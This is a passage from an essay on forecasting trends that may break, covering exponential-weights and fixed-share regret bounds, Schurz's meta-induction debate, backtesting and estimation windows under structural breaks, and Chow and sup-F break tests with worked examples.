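The proof is short. With N methods, the weights add up to N at the start. After T rounds their sum is at least e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is the total loss of the best method, because that method's weight alone is this large. In each round, the sum also shrinks by a factor of at least e^(ηa − η²/8), where a is the weighted average of the methods' losses in that round. (This step uses a standard inequality for numbers between 0 and 1.) By convexity, the forecaster's own loss in the round is at most a. Putting these facts together and taking logarithms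 gives

total regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large when the forecaster learns too slowly, and the second when she overreacts to each result. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the average regret per round at most √(ln N / (2T)).

This shrinks towards zero on any series as the number of rounds grows. It gives Schurz a guarantee that covers the short run as well as the long run, which Reichenbach lacked.

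### What the guarantee is worth on a short series

If a forecaster has eight methods, as in Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves, and 17 rounds, her average regret is at most √(2.08/34), or about 0.25. If the best method has an average loss of 0.10, her average loss will be at most 0.35.

This is a weak guarantee. With absolute errors on a scale from 0 to 1, always forecasting 0.5 guarantees an average loss of at most 0.5 and requires no data. So if the best of the eight methods has an average loss of 0.25 or more, the guarantee is no better than the one she would get by always forecasting 0.5. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.05, she would need 416 rounds, which would take 208 years if each round were a separate six-month test period.

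In practice, she also has to decide how large a miss counts as a loss of 1. A forecast of a growing series can miss by any number of doublings, so she might set the maximum at four doublings, a factor of 16. An average regret of 0.25 is then one doubling, so even with the guarantee, her forecasts could miss by a factor of two more than the best method's in a typical round. The guarantee would not apply if a miss could exceed four doublings.

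The calculation was also optimistic, because it assumed that she knew there would be 17 rounds when she chose η. Schurz gives a bound of 1.77 × √(ln N / T) for a forecaster who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance and adjusts η as she goes. This bound is 0.62 for the same numbers.

Sterkenburg explains that a variant of the algorithm has a better guarantee when errors are squared, because its average regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. For forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, the bound is (ln N)/2T, or 0.06 here. This figure is lower partly because squaring makes errors below 1 smaller. A forecast that misses by a quarter of the whole range has a squared error of about 0.06.

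These figures describe the worst case, and results on most series are better. A weighted average may do very well over 17 rounds, and so may imitate-the-best if one method leads throughout. But a forecaster who expects this is relying on an assumption about her series, because the theorem doesn't rule out much worse results.

Going from 8 methods to 16 raises the theorem's bound only from 0.25 to 0.29, because the bound depends on the logarithm of N. A forecaster who suspects that growth may slow can therefore add several methods that predict a slowdown without losing much if those methods turn out to be wrong.

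### When the best method changes

So far the standard for the forecaster has been the best single method over all the rounds. That standard may be low when the trend changes, because one method may be best before the change and another after it.

Exponential weights also adapt slowly to such changes. Suppose method A is perfect for 20 rounds while method B has a loss of 1 in each, and then they swap. With η = 1, B's weight at the swap is about two billionths of A's, and B needs 21 good rounds to overtake A. If each round is a year, a forecaster would keep relying mostly on A for about 20 years after it stopped working.

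Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm (1998) deals with this by redistributing a little of the weight in every round. The forecaster first updates the weights as before and rescales them to add up to 1. She then replaces each weight w with

(1 − α) × w + α/N

so that no method's weight can fall below α/N. In the example with A and B, if α = 1/16, B keeps about 5% of the weight through its 20 bad rounds and has more than half after only three good ones. The cost is that in every round before the swap, 5% of her forecast came from a method that was doing terribly.

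The choice of α matters. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) points out that α = 0 gives an ordinary Bayesian mixture, which never redistributes any weight, while α = 1 gives fixed weights that never respond to the record. If the forecaster expects one switch in T rounds, a good choice is α = 1/(T − 1). Her average regret, compared with the best sequence of methods that switches once, is then at most

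√([2 ln N + (T − 1) × H(1/(T − 1))] / 2T)

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The earlier bound had ln N where this one has 2 ln N, because the forecaster now has to find two good methods. The other term is the price of not knowing when to switch. For N = 8 and T = 17, the terms are 4.16 and 3.74, and the bound is about 0.48.

We can check that this is reasonable by counting. There are 8 ways to use one method throughout and 8 × 7 × 16 = 896 ways to switch once. If the forecaster treated all 904 as separate methods and used ordinary exponential weights, her bound would be √(ln 904 / 34), or about 0.45. Fixed share gives a bound nearly as low while tracking only eight weights.

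A bound of 0.48 is close to useless by itself, since always forecasting 0.5 guarantees an absolute error of at most 0.5. It can still be better than the bound of 0.25, because it is measured against the best sequence with one switch rather than the best single method. Suppose one method is perfect for eight rounds and then has a loss of 1 in each of the other nine, while a second method has a loss of 1 in each of the first eight and is then perfect. The second method has the lower average loss, 0.47, so ordinary exponential weights guarantee an average loss of at most 0.47 + 0.25 = 0.72. The best sequence with one switch has no loss, so fixed share guarantees at most 0.48.

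A forecaster may not know how many switches to expect. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) gives an algorithm that doesn't need this number, and its bound is worse than fixed share's only by a factor that grows very slowly with T. If a series alternates between a few regimes, she may want to return to methods that worked earlier. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) strengthens the guarantees for algorithms designed to do this. For some losses, switching adds less regret. In *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024), which uses fixed share to detect changes in data, the total regret against a sequence with m stretches grows only in proportion to m × log(T/m).

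None of these bounds guarantees that any method in the pool will be accurate. If all eight growth curves predict continued growth and the series goes flat, the forecaster can match the best of them and still be badly wrong. Fixed share cannot help, because it can move weight only to methods already in the pool.

The bounds also apply to totals over many rounds, so they barely limit the loss in the next one. A forecaster who has matched the best method for 16 rounds can have a loss of 1 in round 17 without violating any bound in this section. This is acceptable for a shop that forecasts demand every week, but the bounds are of little use to a company that has to decide once whether to build a power station.

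### Do all methods do equally well on average?

The computer scientist David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems seem to show that no method of prediction is better than any other. Suppose we want to predict three yearly outcomes, each 0 or 1, so that there are eight possible series. Whatever the past outcomes, half of the series that fit them continue with 0 and half with 1. So every forecasting rule, including imitate-the-best and a rule that always copies the worst method, averages 1.5 correct predictions over the eight series.

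This is compatible with the regret bounds, which guarantee that on every series the forecaster does nearly as well as the best method in her pool. But on a long series picked at random from all the possible ones, the methods in a small pool will probably all do about as well as a coin toss, so matching the best of them achieves very little.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects to giving every possible series equal weight, which amounts to assuming that each outcome is an independent toss of a fair coin. Someone who believed this could never learn from experience. Even if a trend had held for fifty years, she would think it had only a 50% chance of holding the next year. In the long run, her assumption also gives a total probability of zero to the infinitely many series on which meta-induction does better than inferior methods. Schurz argues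 that we should not rule these series out from the start.

According to Schurz, Wolpert has replied that the theorem doesn't depend on this assumption, because we can average over all possible probability distributions instead. Schurz answers that giving equal weight to every distribution again treats all series alike, so the same assumption is now made about distributions. Schurz's answer seems right. The theorem shows that no method is better than another when we average in a particular way, and we don't have to average that way.

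It doesn't follow that meta-induction is better on average under some other weighting. Schurz admits that meta-induction has a small regret in the short run, but he thinks this is worth accepting for a method that does well on regular series and avoids heavy losses on irregular ones. This is like the case for buying insurance. Someone who already knows what kind of series she faces may not need meta-induction, since she can use the method that suits that series from the first round.

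Wolpert's theorem is also less relevant to trends than it appears. Its strong version assumes that every wrong forecast is equally bad, so that forecasting 90 when the actual value is 100 is no better than forecasting 10. Schurz notes that only a weaker version applies when forecasting quantities such as sales.

### From meta-induction back to ordinary induction

The second stage of Schurz's argument starts from the claim that object-induction has the best record so far. Sterkenburg points out that this is not enough, even if we accept the first stage. Object-induction could have more weight than any single rival and still have little influence on the forecast. For example, if it has 20% of the weight and a hundred kinds of fortune-telling have 0.8% each, fortune-telling has 80% in total. If the fortune-tellers agree with each other, the meta-inductivist will mostly follow them. So Schurz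 needs the stronger claim that object-induction has done so much better than its rivals that it has nearly all the weight.

Henderson thinks even this stronger claim would not be enough. It would show that object-induction and meta-induction now give almost the same forecasts. But a coin toss can also happen to agree with careful scientific reasoning, and this gives us no reason to trust the coin. On her view, justification passes from one method to another only if we have good reason to expect them to agree. Object-induction succeeds, when it does, because of how the world is structured, and meta-induction succeeds by using the success of object-induction.

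Her objection matters for whether object-induction is justified as a method, but it matters less to a forecaster, who can simply use the meta-inductive forecast. If that forecast matches a log-linear trend, the forecaster has the same number to act on whether or not relying on the trend is independently justified.

Pitts asks whose version of the record we should use. Billions of people belong to religions that expect exceptions to ordinary induction, such as a resurrection of the dead, and many accept reports that exceptions have already happened. The ancient Stoics defended divination by citing its apparent successes. If we dismiss such reports because they conflict with the normal course of nature, we are using object-induction to compile the record that is supposed to justify it. In practice, the rival to induction is usually induction with a few exceptions, and rarely a method that rejects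 it completely. A prophet who makes only a few predictions may also die before we can use meta-induction to judge how reliable she was.

Schurz replies that he rejects clairvoyance because of its poor record, without assuming beforehand that it is impossible. This is a good answer for methods that make frequent, public predictions, but it is less convincing for rare events long ago, where people dispute what the record contains. Forecasters can usually avoid the problem by writing down every forecast before the outcome is known.

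Sterkenburg also worries that the second stage justifies following object-induction only "for now", because meta-induction will favour another method if object-induction's record gets worse. Schurz replies that "for now" could mean two things. One is that the justification depends on the evidence we have today, which Schurz accepts because the same is true of every scientific theory. The other is that the justification covers only the next event, which Schurz regards as a genuine challenge.

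Schurz responds by extending the game to forecasts of events further in the future. If methods that treat near and distant events alike have done best, meta-induction can support their current predictions about distant events. He expresses this in terms of exchangeability, the assumption that the order of observations doesn't matter. He concedes that the approach cannot support laws that are supposed to hold forever.

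The reply is least helpful to someone worried about a change in trend. Exchangeability rules out structural breaks, and the only reason Schurz gives for relying on exchangeability is its past success. If a series has never had a break, methods that assume exchangeability will look accurate until the first break occurs.

### Which methods belong in the pool?

The guarantees so far assume a finite pool of methods that stays the same. Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that there is generally no optimal strategy for an infinite pool. The formula for the bound suggests why. Suppose the pool contains a separate method for every possible series of T zeros and ones, so that one of them must be perfect. Then N = 2^T, so ln N grows in proportion to T, and the bound √(ln N / 2T) stays at about 0.59 however much data there is.

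Schurz has answered that people can consider only finitely many methods. He has also extended his theorem to pools that keep growing, provided they grow more slowly than exponentially. The logarithm of N then grows more slowly than T, so the average regret still shrinks to zero.

In a 2019 paper, Sterkenburg argued that Schurz needs a result that covers newly added methods anyway, since people keep proposing them. In forecasting, when a series bends, someone soon proposes a curve that bends in the same place and would have had an excellent record. A forecaster who adds it to the pool with credit for forecasts it never made is rewarding hindsight. If it starts with no credit, it may need many rounds to gain influence. Schurz's extended theorem limits the long-run loss of accuracy from such additions, but the loss can still be considerable on a short series.

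A pool can also contain methods that have identical records but make different predictions about the future. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, describes methods that agree with object-induction up to now and then depart from it, one in the next round, another in the round after that, and so on. These are versions of Goodman's "grue". Meta-induction gives them the same weight as object-induction because their records are the same. Bakshi concludes that Schurz's argument cannot justify object-induction even for now, because one of these rivals already disagrees with it about the next event.

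Schurz would keep such methods out of the pool because they are more complicated than the ones they imitate. He measures a method's complexity roughly by the length of the shortest computer program that would carry it out. Bakshi replies that this exclusion gives complicated methods a weight of zero from the start, which assumes that the world will not turn out to follow one of them. Schurz's argument was supposed to work without any such assumption about the future.

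Bakshi also asks how we can recognise object-induction. Schurz and his colleague Paul Thorn have suggested using Norton's theory, in which local facts determine which inductions are good. But Norton's theory and meta-induction can disagree. Marie Curie inferred the crystal form of radium chloride from a principle about crystals. Norton counts this as a good induction because local facts support it, even though it lacked the long record of success that meta-induction relies on.

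Bakshi's objection about the rival methods seems to me the hardest to meet on the narrow question of whether Schurz has answered Hume. It also matters in practice. Take again the series that has doubled every year, and suppose the pool contains both "keep doubling" and "double until this year, then stay flat". The first predicts one doubling next year and the second predicts none, so their average is half a doubling, or growth of 41%. If someone adds another method that has also forecast doubling until now and forecasts no growth next year, the average falls to 26%, although nobody has learned anything new about the series.

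## What a backtest shows when the trend can change

A forecaster learns from a backtest how large a method's average loss was over past forecast origins. What she wants to know is the method's expected loss in the forecast period, which is the sum of three terms:

expected future loss = average past loss + change in conditions + luck in the record

The change in conditions is the method's expected loss under future conditions minus its expected loss under past ones. Luck is its expected loss under past conditions minus its actual loss, so luck is positive when the method did better than expected. Suppose a method had an average squared error of 0.8 in the backtest, although its expected squared error was 1.0. If a structural break raises the expected error to 1.5, the expected future loss is the 0.8 measured in the backtest, plus 0.2 for luck and 0.5 for the change in conditions, neither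 of which the backtest measures. Adding more forecast origins tends to reduce the luck but not the change in conditions.

Conditions can change even when the trend doesn't. In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, the economist Barbara Rossi (2021) considers a variable y = βx + ε, where x and ε are independent and have mean zero. Someone who always forecasts y = 0 has an expected squared error of β² × var(x) + var(ε). If β and both variances are 1, this is 2. If var(x) then triples, the expected squared error doubles to 4, although β hasn't changed. If instead β rises to 1.2 while var(ε) falls to 0.56, the expected squared error stays at 2. Rossi shows that the same can happen to the relative accuracy of two models. She concludes that forecasters should check directly whether accuracy has changed, instead of testing a model's parameters for breaks.

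### The winner's luck

Good luck helps a method achieve the best record, so its past score tends to overstate its accuracy. A method chosen before seeing any results doesn't have this bias, because its luck averages zero. Suppose eight methods are equally good, with an expected loss of 1.00 each, and chance gives each method's average score a standard error of 0.20. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the best of the eight will score about 0.72 on average. Its expected future loss is still 1.00, so its record understates that loss by about 0.28 on average, even if nothing about the series changes.

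This optimism grows with the number of methods. The best of two such methods would score about 0.89, and the best of a hundred about 0.50. It is smaller if the methods make similar errors, as growth curves fitted to the same data usually do. If the methods' scores had a correlation of 0.75, the best of eight would score about 0.86.

Rossi retells a story from the econometrician Halbert White about a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half the people on a mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and tells the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, he writes only to those who received the correct forecast and splits them in half again. If he starts with 1,024 people, one of them will have received only correct forecasts after ten weeks. That record would be impressive for a method picked in advance, but it is not evidence of skill when it is the best of 1,024 guesses,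 because one of them was certain to be right all ten times.

Each method in a backtest uses only data up to the forecast origin, but a forecaster who tries many methods and picks the one with the best score is using the later data to choose. The winner's score therefore tends to be too optimistic. She can avoid this by choosing a method on the earlier part of the record and scoring only that method on the rest, though this leaves her less data for choosing.

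### Many forecasts, few tests

The amount of luck in a record depends on how many independent tests it contains, and overlapping test periods reduce that number. Suppose a series moves by an independent random amount each month, and in each of 36 consecutive months someone forecasts no change over the next 12 months. Each error is the sum of 12 monthly movements, and neighbouring errors share 11 of them. Errors k months apart therefore have a correlation of 1 − k/12, for k up to 12.

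If the movements are normally distributed, the squared errors of forecasts made k months apart have a correlation of (1 − k/12)². Adding up these correlations shows that the average of the 36 squared errors is about as precise as an average of five independent ones. The number is small because the 36 forecasts together depend on only 47 months of movements.

A record can also contain many independent tests but few that include a structural break. If a series has had one break, we have only one example of how each method performs when a break occurs, whether the backtest has ten forecast origins or a thousand.

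### A trend that doubles its slope

An invented series of 13 points shows how a backtest can lead a forecaster to keep the wrong method after a break. The underlying trend rises by 1 a year from year 0 to year 8 and by 2 a year after that. Noise adds 0.5 in even years and subtracts 0.5 in odd years, so the observed values are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and so on. One method fits a least-squares line to all the data so far, while the other fits a line to the last four points. The two lines first differ in their forecasts for year 5:

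| Year | Observed | All-data forecast (error) | Four-point forecast (error) | Total squared error so far: all-data / four-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.10 (−0.60) | 5.5 (−1.0) | 0.36 / 1.00 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 5.70 (0.80) | 5.5 (1.0) | 1.00 / 2.00 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 7.07 (−0.57) | 7.5 (−1.0) | 1.33 / 3.00 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 7.79 (0.71) | 7.5 (1.0) | 1.84 / 4.00 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.06 (0.44) | 9.5 (0) | 2.03 / 4.00 |
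| 10 | 12.5 | 10.23 (2.27) | 10.5 (2.0) | 7.17 / 8.00 |
| 11 | 13.5 | 12.08 (1.42) | 14.0 (−0.5) | 9.18 / 8.25 |
| 12 | 16.5 | 13.68 (2.82) | 15.5 (1.0) | 17.13 / 9.25 |

Before the break, the all-data line is more accurate every year, because a line through only four points bends with the noise. After the break, the four-point line is more accurate every year. (Its perfect forecast for year 9 is a coincidence, because the effects of the noise and the break cancel.)

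A forecaster who always uses the method with the lower total error so far will stay with the all-data line for years 9, 10 and 11 and switch only for year 12. She therefore uses the worse method for three of the four forecasts after the break. Her total squared error over those four years is 8.35. It would have been 5.25 if she had used the four-point line in all four years, and 15.29 if she had never switched.

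A longer stable record makes her switch even later. If the old trend had lasted until year 40, the all-data line would have built up a lead of about 24 instead of 2, and she would have kept it for five forecasts after the break. The delay grows slowly because the all-data line's errors quickly become large after such a big change.

Keeping the old data after a break can give her better forecasts. If the slope had risen only from 1 to 1.2, the all-data line would have had a total squared error of 2.3 over years 9 to 12, compared with 3.9 for the four-point line.

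### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that forecasts are often more accurate when the model is also fitted to some data from before the most recent break, contrary to the usual advice to use only later data. This holds even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened. The older data bias the forecast, but they also reduce the effect of noise.

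The simplest case is a forecast of next year's growth. Suppose yearly growth varies independently around an average with variance σ², and the average then changes by δ. The forecaster has v₁ years of data from before the change and v₂ years from after it, or v years in all. If she forecasts the average growth over all v years, her expected squared error is

σ² + (v₁/v)² × δ² + σ²/v

The first term, σ², is next year's random variation, which no method can avoid. The middle term is the squared bias from the old data, and the last is the noise in her estimate of the average. If she uses only the recent data, the bias disappears but the last term rises to σ²/v₂.

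Comparing the two errors shows that including the old data helps if

δ² < σ² × (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between average growth before and after the change. So the old data help if the change is smaller than the standard error with which she could estimate it. Changes this small are also very hard to detect.

She can do better still by keeping only some of the old data. The expected error is lowest when old data make up a share σ²/(2v₂δ²) of the total, provided that she has enough of them. Suppose growth has a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings a year, and the forecaster has 4 years of data since the change and 16 from before it. Leaving out the unavoidable σ², her expected squared errors are:

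| Data used | Growth changed by 0.1 | Growth changed by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years since the change | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Those 4 years and the 4 before | 0.0075 | 0.0275 |
| Those 4 years and the 16 before | 0.0084 | 0.0596 |

She should use as many old years as new ones for the small change, and no old years for the large one. Pesaran and Timmermann prove similar results for regression models. They also find that old data are more useful if the series has become noisier since the break, because the older observations are then more precise.

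In practice, the forecaster doesn't know δ and often doesn't know when the change happened. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 5,000 series of 100 observations to compare methods that have to cope with this. One method estimates the date of the break and drops everything before it. Another uses a backtest on the last quarter of the data to choose where the data for fitting should start. A third averages the forecasts from many starting points. The table gives their mean squared errors as a fraction of the error from using all the data. The breaks are changes in how strongly one variable affects another, from 1 to 1.5 (small) or from 1 to 2 (large):

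| Method | No break | Small break halfway | Large break halfway | Large break three quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the break date | 1.017 | 0.862 | 0.487 | 0.400 |
| Choose the start by backtest | 1.032 | 0.833 | 0.493 | 0.559 |
| Average over starting points | 1.030 | 0.825 | 0.546 | 0.563 |

Choosing the start by backtest increased the error by about 3% when there was no break and halved it when there was a large break halfway. On these figures, the method is worth using if the chance of such a break is more than about 6%. Breaks smaller than the simulated ones would bring smaller gains.

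The backtest did less well when the break came late. It needed 25 observations for scoring and at least 10 for fitting, so the latest possible starting point was observation 65. The break came at observation 75, so the fitting data always included observations from before the break. A short series of AI models would cause the same problem, because a recent break leaves too few observations both to fit a new trend and to test it.

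Relying on an estimated break date can also make forecasts much worse. In another simulation, only the amount of noise changed, three quarters of the way through. The forecaster should have kept all the data in that case, and dropping the data before the estimated break increased the error by 21%.

Newer methods for choosing the window length also aim to drop old data only when keeping them would do harm. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) considers 500 observations with a break in the middle. Using all of them adds about δ²/4 to the loss, as the formula above implies when v₁/v is one half. The method switches to the most recent 250 only if the added loss exceeds a threshold. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) reports simulations of models with many predictors. Choosing the window did little harm when the parameters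 were stable. When the parameters changed, it lowered the ratio of the root mean square error to the full-sample error by at least 0.28.

On real data, a window that is neither very short nor very long often works best. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) tested rolling windows of 60 to 360 months on monthly inflation. Accuracy improved a lot as the window grew from 60 to 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months worked well. But *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) says there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose a window, and warns that a short one may cover only a calm period. In the financial crisis, forecasters who used short windows had no turbulent years in their data and underestimated the uncertainty.

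### Does accuracy persist?

Economists have studied for decades whether forecasting methods that did well in the past keep doing well. *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, by James Stock and Mark Watson, tested up to 38 indicators, mainly asset prices such as interest rates and share prices, in seven countries with data from 1959 to 1999. They compared forecasts that used each indicator with a benchmark that predicted inflation or output only from its own past. They concluded that an indicator's accuracy in one period seemed unrelated to its usefulness in a later one.

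Of 211 combinations of an asset price, a country and a measure of inflation, about 25% beat the benchmark at forecasting inflation a year ahead in 1971–84, and 36% did so in 1985–99. If success in the two periods were unrelated, we would expect 9% to beat the benchmark in both, but 6% did. So only about a quarter of the combinations that beat it in the first period did so again in the second, compared with 36% of all combinations. For output, we would expect 8% to beat the benchmark in both periods, and 10% did.

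The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates had been a popular predictor of US growth. Forecasts based on it had a mean squared error 0.48 times the benchmark's in the first period and 2.51 times in the second. Chance alone probably doesn't explain such reversals, because most of the improvements over the benchmark were statistically significant.

However, the benchmark beat most of the indicators in both periods, so someone who preferred it because of its past accuracy would usually have been right. But the success of particular indicators did not persist. The 211 combinations were also far from independent, since many countries experienced the same oil shocks and changes in monetary policy.

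Rossi's review describes tests that she and Raffaella Giacomini developed to detect such changes. Their fluctuation test calculates the difference between two methods' squared errors in a rolling window, divides it by a measure of its variability, and takes the largest value over all the windows. The critical value is higher than for an ordinary test, to allow for searching across many windows. They have another test for large, sudden changes, which looks for a single date when the ranking reversed.

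Rossi applies the fluctuation test to forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. A forecast of no change had a mean squared error of 0.0245, and a forecast based on the difference between the two countries' interest rates had 0.0249. An ordinary test finds no significant difference between these errors. But the interest-rate forecast was better in the mid-1980s and not afterwards, which the average errors don't show.

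Errors in opposite directions can hide a problem in the same way. The Federal Reserve's forecasts of US inflation were too low in the 1970s and then too high for about two decades. An ordinary test found no evidence of bias (p = 0.81). A version that looked at shorter periods rejected the joint hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased and used the available information well.

Giacomini and Rossi also have a test for forecast breakdown, which compares a model's errors on new data with its errors on the data used to fit it. If the new errors are much larger, the forecaster has been too confident. The test doesn't identify the cause of the breakdown, which could be a structural break or a model so flexible that it fitted noise.

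A forecasting method can also lose its accuracy because people learn that it works. Rossi quotes Timmermann's argument that investors quickly adopt a successful way of predicting share prices and trade on its forecasts until prices no longer follow the pattern. She also cites evidence that some trading rules stopped working shortly after they were published. This effect is strong in finance, but there is less reason to expect it in areas such as the growth of a technology, where a correct forecast need not stop the trend.

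*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared two forecasts of British inflation, one based on the prices of individual products and the other only on past inflation. Before 2020, the forecast from past inflation was better at every horizon from 1 to 24 months. Afterwards, the forecast from individual prices was better at nearly every horizon. Anyone who relied on a backtest ending in 2019 would have chosen the wrong method for the years when inflation was hardest to predict. The paper is preliminary, and its monthly forecasts after 2020, though numerous, all come from a single episode.

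Most of this evidence concerns economic indicators, whose relationships with inflation and growth depend on policy and on how people respond to it. It gives little reason to think that the rankings of growth curves for a technology are equally unstable. But it shows that a method can have a good record over 14 years, which most forecasters would call long, and then do worse than a simple benchmark.

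### Forecasting when breaks are possible

Forecasters have several ways to protect themselves against breaks, and all of them have a cost. The table gives mean squared errors for the invented series whose slope doubled after year 8:

| Policy | Years 5–8 | Years 9–12 |
|---|---|---|
| All-data line | 0.46 | 3.82 |
| Four-point line | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Line with the lower total error so far | 0.46 | 2.09 |
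| Same, but errors lose half their weight each year | 0.46 | 1.65 |
| All-data line plus its latest error | 2.01 | 1.52 |
| Average of the two lines | 0.70 | 2.11 |

**Discounting old errors.** If errors lose half their weight each year, the forecaster switches to the four-point line in time for year 11 instead of year 12. But a score with this discount is about as precise as an average of three errors, so a little bad luck can make her abandon a good method. This drawback doesn't appear in the table because the noise in this series is so regular. Pesaran and Timmermann describe the same problem with choosing how much of the record to score. If the scoring period is too long, she favours methods that did well long ago, and if it is too short, the ranking is mostly noise.

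She can also discount old observations when fitting a line, instead of discounting old errors when choosing one. According to Rossi, the best weights decline exponentially with age if the parameters change often and by small amounts. After a single large break, the best weights are constant within each regime but differ between regimes.

Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that shifts in level harm forecasts the most. If a series jumps up by 3 and stays there, forecasts from a model that doesn't account for the jump will keep being about 3 too low. Their remedy, called intercept correction, is to add the latest error to the next forecast, which brings the forecasts back to the right level after one bad miss.

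The correction treats all of the latest error as a lasting shift, although much of it is usually noise. If the errors are independent and no shift has occurred, the correction doubles their variance. In the invented series, it more than quadruples the squared error before the break because the noise there always changes sign, which is the worst case for this method. After a change in slope, it removes only part of the error because the gap between the old line and the new trend keeps widening.

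Stock and Watson found that, although individual indicators were unreliable, combining their forecasts improved on the benchmark fairly reliably. Different indicators failed at different times, so their errors partly cancelled. Pesaran and Timmermann note that simple averages are hard to beat. One reason is that weights estimated from a short record are noisy.

The drawback of averaging is that it includes methods that are doing badly. In the invented series, the average of the two lines is less accurate than the all-data line before the break and less accurate than the four-point line after it. Averaging also can't help much if every method misses the change in the same direction, as both lines did in year 10.

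Chen and colleagues reduced this problem with a version of the fixed-share algorithm, which moves weight towards methods that have recently done well. Their combination of three forecasts was about as accurate as the forecast from past inflation before 2020, and more accurate at all 24 horizons afterwards. This is encouraging, but they had monthly data and hundreds of observations. With only a few new observations a year, the algorithm would have much less data for adjusting the weights.

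**Modelling the breaks.** All the remedies so far respond to breaks that have already happened. Pesaran and Timmermann's formulas for the best window even assume that no break occurs in the period being forecast. In a 2006 paper that Rossi describes, Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Timmermann instead assume that breaks will probably continue. They use the number and size of past breaks to estimate how likely future ones are and how large they will be.

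Suppose a series doubles every year, but each year there is a 10% chance that its growth rate changes. The new rate comes from a distribution with a mean of 0.7 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.4. A log-linear forecast for the next five years is 5 doublings. A forecast that allows for these changes is 4.6 doublings, with a standard deviation of 1.0 even without any other sources of error. The central forecast is only moderately lower, but the forecaster now knows it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

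Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, conclude that modelling instability can help but that the results depend on how it is done. A short series is difficult mainly because it has few past breaks to learn from. If the chance of a break is 20% a year instead of 10%, the forecast falls to 4.3 doublings and the standard deviation rises to 1.2. We can hardly tell which chance is right from ten years of data with exactly one break, because the probability of such a record is 39% if the yearly chance is 10% and 27% if it is 20%.

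## How structural-break tests work and where they fail

A backtest can be slow to reveal a break. In the 13-point series from the previous section, growth doubled after year 8, but a forecaster who always used the method with the better record did not switch methods until her forecast for year 12. She could instead test for a break directly by checking whether two trends fit the data much better than one.

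### Testing a date chosen in advance

The simplest break test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, is for a date that the forecaster has picked beforehand. She fits one line to all n observations and calls its sum of squared errors RSS0. She then fits separate lines to the data before and after the date, with sums of squared errors RSS1 and RSS2. If each line has k coefficients, the test statistic is

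F = ((RSS0 − RSS1 − RSS2)/k) / ((RSS1 + RSS2)/(n − 2k))

The numerator is the improvement in fit from using two lines instead of one, divided by the number of extra coefficients, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. Two lines never fit worse than one, so a better fit alone is not evidence of a break. If there was no break, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance, F follows a known distribution, so the forecaster can look up the critical value that F would exceed only 5% of the time.

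In the 13-point series, RSS0 is 13.03. Separate lines for years 0–8 and years 9–12 have sums of squared errors of 2.22 and 0.80. With k = 2 and n = 13, F is (10.01/2)/(3.02/9), or 14.9. The critical value is 4.26, so the forecaster should reject the single line (p = 0.001). The noise in this series alternates regularly instead of being random, so the p-values given for it here are only illustrative.

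She could also require the two lines to meet at the break, which makes sense if growth can change but the level cannot jump. This leaves only one extra coefficient, and F rises to 30.9, against a critical value of 4.96. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, point out that such restrictions make tests much more powerful if they are true.

A rejection does not show that the break happened on the chosen date, because a change at another date can also produce a significant result (Boldea and Hall, 2025, *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*). If the forecaster had wrongly suspected a break after year 5, F would have been 7.0, which is also above 4.26.

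The date also has to come from outside the data, such as the start of a new policy. If she chose year 8 because the plot seemed to bend there, she has searched for the best date, and the ordinary critical value is too low.

### Searching for the date

Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that someone who doesn't know the date should try every possible one and use the largest test statistic. This is the idea behind the sup-F test. If each line must have at least three observations, there are eight possible dates in the 13-point series:

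| Last year of first line | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 15.1 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

The largest value comes at year 6, although the break was at year 8, and the values for years 6 to 9 are almost the same. So the forecaster has strong evidence of a change but doesn't know when it happened. A longer series would not fully solve this, because observations far from the break provide little information about its exact date. Casini and Perron explain that as the series gets longer, the estimated date converges to the right position as a fraction of the series, but its error in years does not shrink to zero.

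The critical value of 4.26 no longer applies, because the forecaster has tested eight dates. If there was no break, the probability that at least one of the eight F statistics exceeds 4.26 could be as high as 40%. A safe correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by eight, which raises the critical value to 9.4. It is stricter than necessary, because F statistics for neighbouring dates use nearly the same data and tend to be high or low together.

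In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of the largest statistic for long series and published tables of critical values, which he corrected in 2003. The critical value depends on how many coefficients can change and how much of the series the forecaster searches for a break.

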